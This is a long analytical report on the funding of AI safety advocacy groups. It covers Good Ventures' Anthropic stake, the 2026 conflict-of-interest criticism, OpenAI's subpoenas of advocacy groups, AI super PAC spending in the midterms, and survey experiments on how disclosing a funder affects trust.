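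Bass claimed that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did, but Good Ventures would not. The latest figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* are from June 2024 and don't show its Anthropic stake. If the stake moved to the foundation in 2025, Good Ventures had nearly $8 billion before it owned any of those shares. Without them, it would be much poorer than it is now but still one of the largest foundations in the country.

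It is less clear whether Anthropic makes up most of the portfolio. Kindora's profile contains an unlabelled figure of $10.1 billion, probably total assets. Kindora dates the return to 2026, but the grants in it match the year to June 2025. Suppose that $500 million of the total was Anthropic stock and the other $9.6 billion has kept its value. At Bass's $7.7 billion, the stock would then be about 45 percent of the portfolio. At $12 billion, the bottom of the wiki's range, it would be 56 percent. So Bass may be right, but only if the stake is bigger than he reported or the foundation has spent heavily since mid-2025. Private foundations have to list their investments in their tax returns, so the full return for that year should show who held the shares in mid-2025.

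Even the lower figure makes the foundation uncomfortably dependent on one company, as any programme officer who reads the news knows. If a $7.7 billion stake lost half its value, the $3.85 billion loss would equal nearly two years of Coefficient Giving's expected grants at the 2026 rate.

The couple say they will not gain from the stock, and there is no sign that they would. ProPublica lists both as unpaid officers of Good Ventures. A nonprofit that sells the stock has to use the proceeds for its charitable purposes. If it follows Coefficient Giving's current plans, about half will go to global health and a large part of the rest to AI safety groups. Those groups therefore stand to gain from a higher Anthropic share price, as a university does when its endowment rises. Critics have not shown any case in which this prospect changed what a group published.

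### What the accused have answered

Anthropic's leaders have mostly disputed the effective altruism label without addressing the money. Curi and Caputo collected their denials, which predate the September attacks. Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models, said it was not a theme of the organisation. Dario Amodei has said he isn't a member. These statements may all be true, but they don't answer Bass's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's connection to the movement.

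Amodei was more forthcoming on the first day of trading, when he told CNBC that the pull between safety and progress was among the "central tensions at the heart of the company", Huamani reports. He compared Anthropic to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. Drivers in this analogy used to go 60, so the cautious speed is still 50% faster than before.

Coefficient Giving's clearest answer remains Berger's denial that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". When Anthropic listed, Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." The same article disclosed that he had been a non-voting observer at Anthropic's board meetings, which helps his critics because it brought him closer to the company than investing alone would have. Luke Muehlhauser had been a full director of Anthropic while running Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, and Jason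 Matheny of RAND had been a trustee, so at least three people connected to the funder had helped oversee the company at various times.

What METR and Tarbell publish is better evidence of their independence than any denial. Mowshowitz's October post on Anthropic discusses METR questioning the methodology of a risk report, in which an AI company assesses the dangers of its own models. Although one such episode can't prove independence, a record of several would come close if the criticism hurt the company.

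### Critics who have nothing to do with Trump

On 6 October, Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, asked who was behind the "existential risk" scare. He found it bizarre that an industry would describe its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to kill everyone within a few years. He coined "REL nexus" for the rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists he kept finding among both the people building AI and those warning about it.

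Two days later Marshall published a follow-up in Talking Points Memo, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. A friend had sent him a RAND report on existential risk from AI. He liked its recommendations, which were essentially to put safety first and let public institutions make the decisions. But he found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to a handful of thinkers (Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord) and the institutes that grew up around them. He concluded that there was "a real garbage-in, garbage-out problem".

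This resembles the House Science Committee's complaint in December 2023 that AI safety research was "often self-referential", and the committee had also cited a RAND report. The charge is about ideas and could be right whoever funded the research. But money may partly explain the pattern, since Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $51.8 million and also supported Bostrom's old institute at Oxford. When one donor funds both the researchers who wrote the early papers and the think tank that cites them, such footnotes will appear without the donor asking for them.

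Marshall granted that the risks might be real but said he could find no reliable narrators. His distrust is in one respect worse for AI safety groups than the memo, which came from a Republican adviser trying to beat them. Marshall was trying to decide whom to believe, and he still would not take their word, even though he favoured strong public control of AI, as most of them do.

Others outside the administration were also critical of the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The day after the listing, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Wall Street was making "some very weird people very wealthy". Shultz's argument is about the new money that Anthropic's employees will soon be able to give away, and it hardly depends on Moskovitz's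 old grants.

On the right, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) added AI safety to an existing campaign against what the group calls the "censorship industry". It described METR as Anthropic's favored evaluator, objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and warned that Congress might force AI companies to admit such evaluators. It also criticized METR for working with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. In 2023, critics had presented RAND as a billionaire's instrument. RAND's accounts support the complaint about federal money far better, but the two complaints together suggest that some readers are suspicious first and look for a funder afterwards.

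### Who spread the backlash

In a study for the site Model Republic, Johnston asked whether the backlash was honest scepticism or an organised campaign by the AI industry. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to find more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that were pushing the criticism, and charted how often each account made each of the nine attacks per day. Besides the insults, those attacks included criticism of METR and the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

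Every line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay probably also contributed to the criticism of METR. Besides the White House and the industry's political groups, the most vocal accounts included some tied to Andreessen Horowitz and to the *All-In* podcast. Johnston links the podcast to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. Frequent posters with no known industry connection included Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing critic who regards the safety fears as industry hype.

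The study is good evidence that people with a financial interest in light regulation were vocal, but weaker evidence of how much of the backlash they caused. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from them. One would expect a spike after a post with 173 million views whether there was a coordinated campaign or just many annoyed people reading the same thing on the same day. The study also classifies the liability argument as an attack, which counts an ordinary policy position as part of the backlash. Johnston did not run the same analysis on accounts spreading Coxon's warning, which might have revealed a similar network on the other side.

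Model Republic is also involved in the dispute. Its website links to the social media accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct.

Model Republic's second investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, has stronger evidence of organisation. It reports that for more than a year over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The payments apparently went through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most of the posts carried no disclosure. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action.

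The finding is only probable, because just the one post was disclosed as an advertisement. If the rest of it holds, the industry's side was paying people per post to express opinions, which is much more direct than anything critics have shown about Good Ventures. The criticism of Good Ventures could still be right, since a paid influencer can report accurately what a tax return says.

### Compared with the charge of 2023

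The claim of common funding has gained the least strength. It rests on the same grant records as before, and Weiss-Blatt's October total had already shown how much a figure based on them can exaggerate. But the source of the funder's wealth has changed. In 2023 it was mainly Facebook, and defenders could truthfully say that no AI company was paying for the fellows. That is still true, but by the end of 2026 the foundation behind most of the grants may hold nearly half its assets in one AI company, which makes the defence sound like a technicality.

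Critics used to make the weak claim that the funder gives AI safety groups a common direction by instructing them. They now claim that instructions are unnecessary because everyone involved understands where the money comes from, which is hard to test. If they are right, grantees should go easy on Anthropic when the stakes for its shares are highest. But on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the group had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists two general support grants to the Center for AI Safety, of $5.16 million and $4.03 million.

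The behaviour of the group and Moskovitz fits a simpler explanation than Bass's theory, which is that they are worried about AI. A defender of the theory could call the statement free publicity, but this would be a strange way to promote the company. The statement was timed to reach investors as they were deciding whether to buy, and the group's main funder probably owned billions of dollars of the stock. The next day, Moskovitz also told the Times that Anthropic should slow down.

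The charge of financial gain has become much stronger. Politico's case three years earlier involved a modest investment, a promise to give away the returns and a licensing plan that might or might not have helped Anthropic. Critics can now point to a stake worth billions, an evaluator that Anthropic's chief executive recommended, and a draft law that the company wrote. They still have not shown that the policies the groups recommend would raise the company's share price. A rule that put evaluators inside every leading laboratory might burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. But a slowdown, which Moskovitz and Coxon asked for, would hurt Anthropic, which had just told investors how fast it was growing.

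The 2026 version makes a stronger case for a conflict of interest but does little to show a conspiracy. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, and Coefficient Giving could reduce this one by having the nonprofit sell its Anthropic shares. Until it does, each rise in Anthropic's share price will increase both the groups' funding and the figure their critics can cite.

### From memes to investigations

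The attacks in September were posts, interviews, articles and a memo. Bass demanded a congressional investigation, but neither Scribner nor Curi and Caputo reported an official inquiry into Coefficient Giving. The nearest precedent is Ted Cruz's letter of September 2024, but Cruz addressed his questions to RAND.

Other donors have already faced some of what a more serious effort would involve. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that directed the Treasury to trace the funding of groups involved in political violence and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation was financing it. The following month the Wall Street Journal reported plans for changes at the IRS that would make it easier to open criminal investigations of left-leaning groups. An official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included George Soros, the country's best-known Democratic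 donor.

Moskovitz was one of the ten largest political donors of 2024, and that year he wrote of his "anxiety about potential retribution". His case differs from Soros's, and nothing in his AI grants resembles political violence, but an investigation could do harm even if it found nothing. If lawyers advised Good Ventures to suspend grants on AI policy for a year, most of the policy groups in Washington would immediately need other funding.

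The link to Anthropic gives an unfriendly government a second way to threaten the grantees' funding. It could leave the foundation alone and go after the company through contracts, export rules or a well-timed post from the president. If the share price fell far enough, the grantees' funding would suffer too. Before 2025, a quarrel between the White House and an AI company did not threaten a think tank's budget. Now a think tank could lose part of its income because of such a quarrel, even if it had spent the year criticising the company.

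## Groups with other donors: did it protect them?

Some AI safety groups never relied on Good Ventures, so they could not be forced to close if Moskovitz changed his mind or the foundation's Anthropic shares lost value. But having other donors seldom stopped people from asking which rich patron was behind a group. If it wasn't obviously Moskovitz, they named or suspected someone else.

### Five groups and their supposed patrons

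Five organisations with little or no known money from Good Ventures allow a rough comparison.

| Group | Known source of money | Patron named or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency | A circle of donors around Moskovitz |
| SaferAI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic, through Tallinn |
| Encode | A grant from FLI in 2024 | Elon Musk, or another rival of OpenAI |
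| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic, and other donors it doesn't name | The AI industry |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | None directly, though Axios mentioned it alongside groups funded by Coefficient Giving |

FLI is the clearest case of a group that having a different donor didn't protect. Its accounts show that nearly all its income came from Buterin's gift, but critics still put it on the same lists as Moskovitz's grantees. Much less is on record about who funds Encode and Public First Action. Advocacy nonprofits can keep their donors private, so outsiders can't rule out that some of Moskovitz's money reached these two groups.

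Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want AI regulation, fared best. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes it as backed by tech workers. Its Democratic critics complained about its tactics, warning that opposing some Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, defended one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, by saying he had been fighting for AI safeguards. These were ordinary arguments about strategy, which the group could answer without disclosing its finances.

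We can't safely credit the donors for this. Guardrails was only a few months old, and its critics also wanted AI regulation, so they had little reason to look for a sinister funder. The other groups also differ in more than their funding. FLI called for a pause in AI development and buys advertising, SaferAI publishes ratings of AI companies, and Public First Action is tied to three super PACs. Any of these activities would make enemies regardless of who funded it.

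The comparison also leaves out groups that nobody attacked. These five stand out because someone wrote about their money, while an obscure group funded by members' dues may have had no trouble. So the five cases show that a separate donor doesn't guarantee protection, but not how much it helps on average.

### OpenAI's subpoenas and the search for Musk

Encode, the youth-led group that campaigns for AI laws, had the most serious trouble over its funding. In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

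The subpoenas came out of litigation between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which Musk was challenging OpenAI's attempt to become a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The San Francisco Standard, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, reported that OpenAI asked Encode for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding the group.

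Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said his watchdog group had received a subpoena nearly identical to Encode's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), another critic of its restructuring.

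Calvin made the matter public that October in a post on X accusing OpenAI of legal intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on and that using a sheriff to serve a subpoena was standard. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He said the company had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards.

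Kwon had a point about Encode, since a company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a brief filed in his support. That reason explains the subpoena to The Midas Project less well, because the brief was Encode's. A list of donors would also be enough to show whether Musk gave the watchdog money, without its correspondence with reporters.

As part of its search, OpenAI sent requests to Jeffrey Gardner, a New Yorker who teaches students for the law school entrance exam and whose home belongs to a company named Tesla Place. OpenAI called him a "prop" that concealed the real identity of one of its opponents. According to Gizmodo, Gardner said the company was named after a street where he used to live and had nothing to do with Musk.

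Encode and CANI denied ties to Musk or to Meta, which OpenAI also suspected. The Decoder called the connection to Musk unsubstantiated, and none of this coverage reports a payment from him to any of the groups. At the end of August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from asking further questions about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, and said that questions about any part Meta had played in the offer would have to wait (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

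Public records do show a weak link between Musk and Encode, since Musk was an early donor to FLI, which gave Encode a grant in 2024. FLI relied on Buterin's money by then, but someone mapping donors could still connect Musk to Encode.

In 2023, Politico knew about a grant from Open Philanthropy and asked whether it had influenced what the fellows did. OpenAI instead looked at what the groups were saying about it and suspected that a competitor had paid them to say it. Having several donors does little to protect a group from OpenAI's kind of suspicion. A full list of donors and amounts would answer it better, but few groups will want to give one to a company that has just subpoenaed them.

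### Safety money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, the same month that OpenAI served Encode, some of OpenAI's own backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation. Its filing for that year shows that it raised $50.3 million, NOTUS reported. More than 99 percent of the total came from four people who each gave $12.5 million: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

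Relying so heavily on its main donors hurt the industry group. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. He and his wife had given the same amount in all of 2025. Pressure on one donor can therefore hurt a well-funded industry group, just as a hostile campaign against Moskovitz could hurt a dozen think tanks.

By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual supporters had also spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its advocacy nonprofit.

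Calling this small-donor money would be wrong, since Curi doesn't give the number of donors or a typical gift, and one of the donors interviewed, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund. Eliosoff started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, and feared that a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence. He has given to both parties. He is also active in New York's effective altruism community, and Bhatt's employer gets tens of millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, so a critic could easily link either man to the old network.

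Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, has a more obvious patron in Anthropic. The group had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026, according to Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead it. Axios reported that Anthropic, which had given $20 million, was the only donor the group had disclosed, so at least $30 million must have come from others. Reuters reported a $20 million donation from Anthropic on 22 July, so the company may since have doubled its contribution.

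*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its money must not be used on elections. In the second quarter, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its affiliated super PAC that backs Democrats. Public First Action had plenty of other money, so it could have done this without breaking Anthropic's condition. But if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns. The condition therefore restricts how Anthropic's own money is spent but does much less to separate Anthropic from the election spending.

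The network's main super PAC, Public First, has to name its donors. It raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million, or roughly 60 percent of the total. The super PAC had many donors, but most of its money came from people at companies that AI laws would regulate.

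These donors changed how journalists described the money, but not in a way that helped. Sledge, writing for the left-leaning news site The Intercept, presented Public First and Leading the Future as two parts of an AI industry that had hoped to act as "kingmaker" in the midterms. Sledge reported that Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future and supports tighter rules, but still combined the two networks' spending. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in New York, who lost to a fellow Democrat, Micah Lasher.

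Sledge did not need to mention Moskovitz. The headline's "lobby" included a safety group that had found a large new donor, alongside the super PAC that the group was created to fight. Public anger at data centres and fear of job losses made this a bad year to be associated with the AI industry. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, which suggests that the networks thought their support could hurt a candidate.

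Leading the Future's descriptions of its opponents don't seem to depend much on who their donors are. It has spoken of a "vast force" trying to slow AI and keep American workers from benefiting. When Axios asked about the $48 million, it replied that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. The reply didn't mention the donors. The larger number of donors may have made the old accusation less useful, but Leading the Future also had good reason to avoid the subject, because four people had provided nearly all of its first-year funding.

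Curi's article is more discouraging because it isn't hostile, yet Coefficient Giving still features in its account of the new donors. Curi presents the researchers' donations as a sign that safety advocates are gaining political strength, but also writes that the donations add to the work of groups that Coefficient Giving and others have funded for years. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as close to many AI executives, "especially at Anthropic".

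The results in November don't settle whether voters cared who paid. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts $250 million from cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, about $170 million of it from crypto. In the competitive races, most of the money backed losers. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs supported also lost. Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory ...". But a candidate can lose for many reasons, and the safety side's preferred candidate had already lost the most expensive primary.

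### Experiments on naming a funder

Unlike comparisons of real groups, experiments can keep the organisation the same and change only what people know about its backers. A number of experiments outside AI have consistently found that a suspect funder lowers trust, but they give little reason to think that a longer list of donors restores it.

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists. Each person read about the findings of nine studies and said how much they believed them. The researchers then revealed a randomly chosen conflict of interest for each study and asked how it changed the person's trust. Trust in the economic findings fell by 34 percent on average among ordinary Americans and by 25 percent among the most prominent economists.

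The amount of money had little effect on trust. In one example, the author of a study on a trading strategy had taken consulting fees from a company that used such strategies. A fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. A research grant from the company reduced trust by an average of 34 percent across all amounts, somewhat less than a fee did. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees hope to get less than half of their income from any one source. If readers of think tank reports react as these people did, cutting a donor's share from 80 percent to 45 percent would restore only a little trust.

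Control over the work had a larger effect. When a company supplied the data for a study and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52 percent. When respondents learned that the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12 percent. A think tank could apply this finding by publishing the terms of its grants, including whether the donor sees drafts.

These percentages are approximate because the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" lower trust as a 20 percent fall and a "serious" loss as 50 percent. Asking people how a conflict affects their trust right after telling them about it probably also encourages them to report a fall. The financial conflicts involved companies with something to gain, so the results apply more directly to Anthropic's gifts than to a foundation's.

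*The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,580 people in the UK. It asked about the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, Cancer Research UK, and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, through which Philip Morris funded research. People trusted the company significantly less than the other two, but their trust in the foundation fell once they understood where its money came from. The foundation therefore protected the company's science only while people didn't know who was funding it, and in Washington reporters and rival groups make sure that people find out.

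In an experiment reported in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people an invented political attack ad and varied whether the group behind it had small or large donors. Revealing the donors made the ad less effective, and the researchers found no advantage for groups with small donors over groups with large ones.

Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, showed another attack ad to 2,020 people recruited online. Some versions ended by naming the sponsor's top donors, one of whom had given $3 million. Naming them seemed to make the ad slightly less effective, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Telling viewers that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" made hardly any difference. If that is typical, keeping donors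 secret does a political group little harm with voters, while naming a millionaire donor may hurt it slightly.

Potential donors seem to prefer charities with a wide base of support. In a survey experiment, 1,016 Americans who give to charity chose twelve times among three hypothetical international charities, and could reject all three. They were 4.2 percentage points less likely to pick a charity that depended on a handful of wealthy donors than one with many small donors. Financial transparency raised the chance by 10.3 points. *Why Donors Donate*, which reports the experiment, suggests that people want their own gift to matter, rather than that they distrust the rich. Having many donors could therefore help a group attract more small donations without making it more credible to senators.

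A policy group's most important audience is the officials who read its reports. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist, ran a randomised experiment in which public servants in British Columbia judged the credibility of policy studies attributed to different authors. Many found a study more credible when it appeared to come from a university than from a think tank or advocacy group, according to UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). The experiment varied the author's institution but not the funder. For CSET, this suggests that Georgetown's name on the cover may improve a report's reputation with officials more than any change in CSET's donors would.

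None of these experiments told some readers that a think tank had one funder and others that the same think tank had a mixture, so they don't directly test whether mixed funding helps. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) provide the nearest evidence in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, but they varied a research project's partners, not its funders. They described a proposed health study to 526 Americans recruited online, using every possible combination of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

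People rated how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research, from 1 to 7. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64. Adding any single partner made no statistically clear difference, but adding all three raised the score to 4.56. The three partners without Kellogg's scored 5.29. In a second experiment, 627 people rated partners for a study of genetically modified grain. Adding all three partners to Kellogg's raised the score by nearly as much, from 3.95 to 4.80, but that increase could have been chance.

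Besley and colleagues also asked another group to explain their views in their own words. Of the 120 people who read about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69 percent called the company a problem, and 30 percent thought the other partners might keep it in check, though some of them only hoped so. If people think about funders the same way, a think tank with one distrusted donor would gain a little from adding several respected ones and more from giving up that donor's money, which few AI policy groups can afford to do.
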